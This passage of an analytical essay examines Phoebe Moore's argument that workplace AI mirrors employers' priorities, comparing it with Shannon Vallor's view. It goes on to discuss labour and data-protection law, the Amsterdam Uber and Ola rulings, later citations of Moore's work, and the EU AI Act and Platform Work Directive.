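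A smaller OECD study did include workers. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) reports a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms. The experiment used a simulated management system, which Milanez altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. After consultation, workers, managers and members of the works councils, which represent a firm's employees, could agree on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

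This is some evidence for the milder 2019 form of Moore's argument, in which employers and workers could agree on a better standard. If the *Capital & Class* form is right, we would expect employers to resist any standard that gets less out of each hour. The experiment doesn't really test that, because the participants expected the agreed design to preserve the gains. A harder test would be a design that improved the jobs but cost the firm money. The experiment also involved only three firms, and it is easier to agree about a simulation than about real shifts.

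### Vallor's mirror and Moore's

The philosopher Shannon Vallor also describes AI as a mirror in *The AI Mirror* (2024). In an interview with New Humanist (2024), she rejected the idea that AI systems are minds and called them "mathematical mirrors of our minds". Unlike Moore's mirror, Vallor's mostly reflects humanity's recorded past. A program that learns from old texts and decisions will tend to repeat their patterns, and people may then take those patterns as a guide to what is possible. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers this point about time the most original part of the book.

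Vallor, like Moore, asks which humans AI reflects. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in a review of her book also titled *The AI Mirror*, quote her remark that the reflections show what people valued enough to record, "But not all humans". They also describe her concern that developers apply AI within a narrow range of interests that users may mistake for universal ones. Vallor also has a version of Moore's reversal, in which people reduce themselves to machines that process inputs and produce outputs. She calls this "reverse adaptation", a term she takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner.

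Hiring software that learns from past decisions fits both accounts. One of Moore's examples is HireVue, a system that assesses applicants' words and expressions in filmed interviews. It is meant partly to avoid the bias of interviewers who are tired or prefer people like themselves. But Moore argues that if the software learns from earlier managers' choices, it may give higher scores to the expressions of the group they favoured. The software would then reflect the people who used to do the firm's hiring.

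The example of the two call-centre workers shows how Moore's account differs from Vallor's. The first formula puts A ahead because the employer gave calls a weight of 0.8 and problems solved a weight of zero. It doesn't learn from any historical record, so a fuller and fairer record of human experience would help with Vallor's problem but wouldn't help B. Moore asks whose reflection this is, and here the score reflects what the employer wants.

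Vallor's idea that AI extends the patterns of the past also seems too strong for general-purpose models, which can solve mathematical problems that nobody had solved. It still fits a program that ranks job applicants by their resemblance to earlier recruits.

Moore and Vallor also look for different solutions. Vallor wants engineers, entrepreneurs and policymakers to develop "technomoral wisdom", which combines virtues such as honesty and justice with humility and open-mindedness. Smith and Bakiner note that her book offers little guidance on governance, and Lee finds some of its proposals short on institutional detail. A wiser engineer might well ask the call centre why workers get no credit for solving problems, but the employer could still insist on the first formula. In the digital democracy that Moore imagines, A and B would have a say in the formula.

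## What the argument means for labour law and who has used it, 2019 to 2026

Moore hopes workers will get a say in how software assesses them, but doesn't propose a law that would give them one. The abstracts of the journal article, the Berlin paper and the *Capital & Class* version contain no proposals for legal rules. They end with the question of whose reflection is in the mirror, which might be a useful starting point for a lawyer but isn't a legal test that a judge can apply.

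The *Social Europe* essay discusses law a little more directly. Moore asked how workers could be sure that decisions about them were fair and accurate if they couldn't see the data their employer held. She thought the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, should help "to some extent", but she didn't assume it would. She also saw risks for employers, since someone might later dispute the accuracy of a company's predictions or hold its personnel department responsible for discrimination. But her remedy, worker control of workplace tools, is political. The essay doesn't specify whether workers would exercise that control through a works council, a collective agreement or ownership of the firm, and each would need different legislation.

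Moore's doubts about the GDPR proved reasonable. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Ponce Del Castillo and Taes, in their chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Law* (Cambridge University Press), describe how a drivers' union took the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to court in Amsterdam under the regulation. In March 2021 the district court rejected most of the drivers' claims. It accepted that staff had taken part in the decisions and that these did not significantly affect the drivers. In April 2023 the appeal court largely disagreed. It found too little evidence of human involvement, and ordered Uber to hand over data such as drivers' profiles and individual ratings and to explain its automated decisions. Ola had to explain how it allocated work and set fares.

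So the drivers eventually won access to information about how the companies assessed them, but no influence over what the companies rate. Data protection law mostly covers access, accuracy and proper use. It is therefore more useful to a worker who thinks an assessment is inaccurate than to one who thinks it measures the wrong things.

### A score as a decision by the employer

Labour law has more to offer the second worker. In the abstract of "Negotiating the Algorithm", De Stefano argues that a vital function of labour law is to limit managerial prerogative in order to protect workers' dignity. He thinks workers would still need labour law if they had a universal basic income, because the law protects much more than their income. He also wants workers' representatives to help govern management software, so that humans remain "in command".

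Neither abstract combines the two arguments, but they fit together well. Suppose the call centre in the earlier example dismisses B, who takes fewer calls than A but solves more problems, for having the lower score. If a tribunal treats the score as a measurement of B's ability, B can only object that the software miscounted, which it didn't. A tribunal that accepts Moore's view would instead see in the score the employer's decision that calls matter and solved problems don't. That decision is an exercise of managerial prerogative, so B can challenge it in the same way as a supervisor's order.

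This gets B a hearing, but B could still lose, because employers may lawfully set ordinary priorities such as answering calls quickly. B would need a legal ground, such as a collective agreement that requires consultation on performance measures, or a health and safety rule that the pace of work violates. Discrimination law might provide another. If B takes longer over calls because of a stammer, many legal systems would require the employer to justify the weight it gives to speed or make an adjustment, even if the counts are accurate.

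A lawyer can make the legal argument using only the 2019 form of Moore's thesis, without having to convince a tribunal that the score serves the extraction of surplus value. The lawyer could probably make it without citing Moore at all, since Ponce Del Castillo and Taes also point out that people set the rules and parameters of these systems, and that employers need to settle who is responsible before introducing them. Moore also suggests that the word "intelligence" makes people forget this.

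De Stefano warns that an extreme case of the same mistake, giving robots legal rights and obligations, would harm workers. An employer might then blame the machine for B's dismissal.

Keeping humans in command also requires more than having a human somewhere in the process. Evidence that staff had intervened was enough for the district court in Amsterdam. But a supervisor who approves every dismissal the software recommends takes part in the process and decides little. Workers' representatives who helped set the weights would have more control, even if nobody reviewed each score.

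The American labour lawyer Brishen Rogers argues in *Data and Democracy at Work* (2023) that labour law helps to determine which technologies employers adopt. If the law lets employers monitor staff freely and makes it hard to form a union, software that speeds up work or makes workers easier to replace is attractive. The same software takes more time and trouble to introduce if employers have to negotiate over new monitoring. The OECD's survey of managers partly fits this, since American managers reported more such software than European ones. But Japanese managers reported the least, which labour law alone probably doesn't explain. If Rogers is right, legislators, whom Moore's abstracts leave out, are among the people who decide what workplace software reflects.

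### Who has used the article

Lawyers seem to have made little use of Moore's argument, even in work on closely related subjects. The catalogue record for Moore's Berlin paper lists only one citing work, although the catalogue mainly covers economics and will miss many citations in law journals. That work is Özkiziltan and Landini's *Trustworthy and human-centric?* (2025), an article on the EU's AI Act. They argue that gaps in the Act will give technology companies more freedom in how they design workplace AI and worsen the imbalance of power at work. They want a separate EU directive on AI in the workplace.

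Moore also asks who designs the tools and whose power they serve, but Özkiziltan and Landini focus on regulation in their abstract and don't question the concept of intelligence there. They cite the Berlin paper in *Trustworthy and human-centric?*, but the reference list doesn't show how much they drew on it.

Cole, Cant and colleagues (2022), social scientists at the Oxford Internet Institute, cite the journal article in *Politics by Automatic Means?*, their paper on the weakness of ethical guidelines for AI at work. They use it only to refer readers to Moore's discussion of "machine-determined 'intelligence'", in a passage on how a technology can favour one way of organising people over another. Moore was the editor who handled their paper, so the citation is weak evidence that the article had found new readers.

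Cole and colleagues' main argument differs somewhat from Moore's. She wants people to examine the word "intelligence", while they want researchers to stop treating AI as special and to study it like any other workplace technology since the spinning jenny. They argued this partly on the grounds that the AI systems of the time were narrow. That point is out of date, but the comparison with older machinery doesn't depend on it. Moore would probably accept the comparison, since she emphasises scientific management herself. Cole and colleagues also show how small the field was. Their database search for "AI ethics" returned 2,922 results, but after narrowing it to social science and reviewing what remained, they found only 58 publications about work and employment.

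Ponce Del Castillo and Taes also cite Moore, but for a 2016 article with Andrew Robinson on the "quantified self", which they use to support a remark about the quantification of workers. Their chapter doesn't discuss her argument about intelligence.

More strangely, *Responding to the challenge of AI* (2025), an article in the ILO's journal, the *International Labour Review*, doesn't cite Moore's article, although its argument is very close to hers. It argues that work has rewarded "functional" intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, and neglected two other kinds: the ability to create values and give work meaning, and the freedom to question goals and habits. It also argues that AI has narrowed people's idea of intelligence to the functional kind. It cites De Stefano's article from the special issue, which comes immediately before Moore's, but seems to have reached a similar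 position without her.

*Responding to the challenge of AI* argues that better jobs would bring out a fuller human intelligence, while Moore doubts that human intelligence is a fixed thing at all. The paper's view gives employers and unions a definite aim, such as jobs with more room for creativity. But it also relies on claims about what AI can't do. One of these, that AI can't go beyond past data to make breakthroughs, has since been overtaken by AI's results in mathematics. Moore's question about who chooses which abilities to favour doesn't depend on machines lacking those abilities.

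Of these works, Fox (2024) makes the fullest use of Moore's ideas in *Artificial Intelligence and the Black Hole of Capitalism*, but he cites the companion article by Engster and Moore, not the mirror article. He takes the companion's claim that AI is a "specific capitalist mediation", or one of the means by which capital accumulates, and builds on it to argue that nobody can tell what AI is capable of without looking at the economy that uses it. He then drops the Marxist framework and studies how people, machines, goods and money affect one another. Fox is a social scientist and is more interested in economic theory than in workers' rights.

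None of these works applies the journal article's argument to a legal problem, perhaps because lawyers already had De Stefano's article in the same issue, which starts from a concept they use every day. The embargo on the manuscript can't have helped, but it is a less likely explanation because the Berlin paper has been free to download since 2019.

### What EU law covers in December 2026

Two EU laws now deal directly with software that manages workers. The AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it applies without national legislation. The Platform Work Directive, from the same year, covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app or website. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law.

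The AI Act resembles a product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI and puts others on a "high-risk" list, which places extra duties on the companies that build or use these systems. The list includes software for recruiting, promoting and dismissing people, for allocating tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance. The bans have applied since February 2025. The employment rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest.

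The table compares some of the worries in Moore's writing with the two laws, largely as Ponce Del Castillo and Taes describe them.

| Worry | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software judges workers' emotions | Bans this at work if the software uses biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons | Limits the use of data on emotional or psychological states |
| Workers don't know how software judges them | Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system | Platforms must disclose their systems, explain decisions and review them on request |
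| Nobody is accountable | High-risk systems need human oversight | Platforms must provide human oversight and involve workers' representatives |
| Monitoring causes stress and overwork | Mostly leaves this to health and safety law | Platforms must assess the risks and may not put undue pressure on workers |
| The employer alone decides what counts as good work | Leaves the choice to the employer | Leaves the choice to the platform, subject to consultation |

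The ban on emotion recognition covers software that infers an employee's mood from the voice or face. It probably doesn't cover the kind of call-centre tool Moore described, if that tool works only from the words in emails and calls. Tiredness and pain don't count as emotions, so employers may still use software to detect them. Ponce Del Castillo and Taes also worry that an employer could claim a safety purpose while having another one in mind. According to *AI at Work* (2025), an explainer from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Commission's guidelines also let a company use emotion recognition to train someone if the results don't reach the personnel department and can't affect the person's job.

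Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask for an explanation when an employer bases a seriously harmful decision on a high-risk system, so Ponce Del Castillo and Taes slightly overstate their case when they write that the Act gives workers no specific rights. An explanation would help with one of B's problems, not knowing what to dispute. The Platform Work Directive goes further but covers only platform work, so it protects an Uber driver with a low rating but not a factory worker who takes instructions from a headset.

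The Act's definition of AI creates a less obvious gap, because the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work* (Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon, 2025) traces how legislators arrived at the definition. The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI by a list of programming techniques, while the final text refers to a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions.

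B's score comes from such a rule, because the employer chose the weights. The formula therefore falls outside the AI Act, however much harm it does, although the GDPR and ordinary labour law still apply. If the employer then trains software on the scores to pick recruits, that software is high-risk under the Act, even though it favours fast workers just as the formula does. A law about artificial intelligence is poorly suited to a problem that can arise without it, which is a reason to prefer a directive on managing workers by software of every kind.

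### Moore's position in 2025

Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon call the AI Act probably the strongest law so far that bears on workers' rights, but argue that it puts business first. In 2020 the Commission already aimed to "promote the development and deployment of AI". Of the two parliamentary committees in charge of the Act, one dealt with consumers and the internal market and the other with civil liberties and justice, but neither dealt with employment. Trade unions played no significant part in the process, although the European Trade Union Confederation, which represents 45 million workers, pressed for employers to consult workers about new systems.

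This is decent evidence that workers had less influence than companies. Moore and colleagues also emphasise that ChatGPT disrupted the negotiations when no strike or recession had. That is less convincing, because legislators writing a law on AI had to respond to a major new kind of AI regardless of who sold it. The commentary also wrongly describes testing in a "sandbox", a trial environment supervised by regulators, as compulsory for workplace systems. Under the Act, companies choose whether to take part.

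The commentary keeps two of Moore's earlier concerns: whose interests AI serves, and the habit of attributing human abilities to machines. Moore and colleagues observe that inference "was once a human prerogative" and find it worrying that people ascribe agency to machines when workers have so little. It is hard to deny in 2026 that AI systems infer things, so their worry about who takes responsibility is more useful.

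Moore and colleagues leave out the mirror metaphor, the history of intelligence and the theory about surplus value, and they never cite the mirror article in their text. They still write about capitalism, but their evidence consists of committee assignments, draft definitions and union demands. This makes their argument easier to check than the *Capital & Class* version, but they also say less about why employers value some abilities over others.

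Moore's remedy has also changed. In 2020 she imagined workers running the control rooms, and in 2025 she and her co-authors want them to have a right to refuse. They doubt that telling workers about surveillance is enough, or that workers can ever truly consent to it. The research project behind the commentary, the University of Essex's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work*, also has less faith in labour law than De Stefano did, and considers it insufficient to protect workers fully.

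Moore and colleagues go too far in claiming that the AI Act leaves no room for rejecting AI. The ban on emotion recognition does reject a use of AI, even if legislators made that decision on workers' behalf. Article 2(11), which they quote, also lets member states and collective agreements give workers better protection than the Act does. A union with enough bargaining power could therefore negotiate a right to refuse AI without a change to EU law.

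Such a right might not do much for B alone. A has no reason to refuse a score that favours A, and an employer might prefer people who accept scoring, so B would need protection against retaliation. B's refusal would also leave the formula unchanged for everyone else. A collective agreement on the weights would help B more and is closer to what Moore hoped for in 2020.
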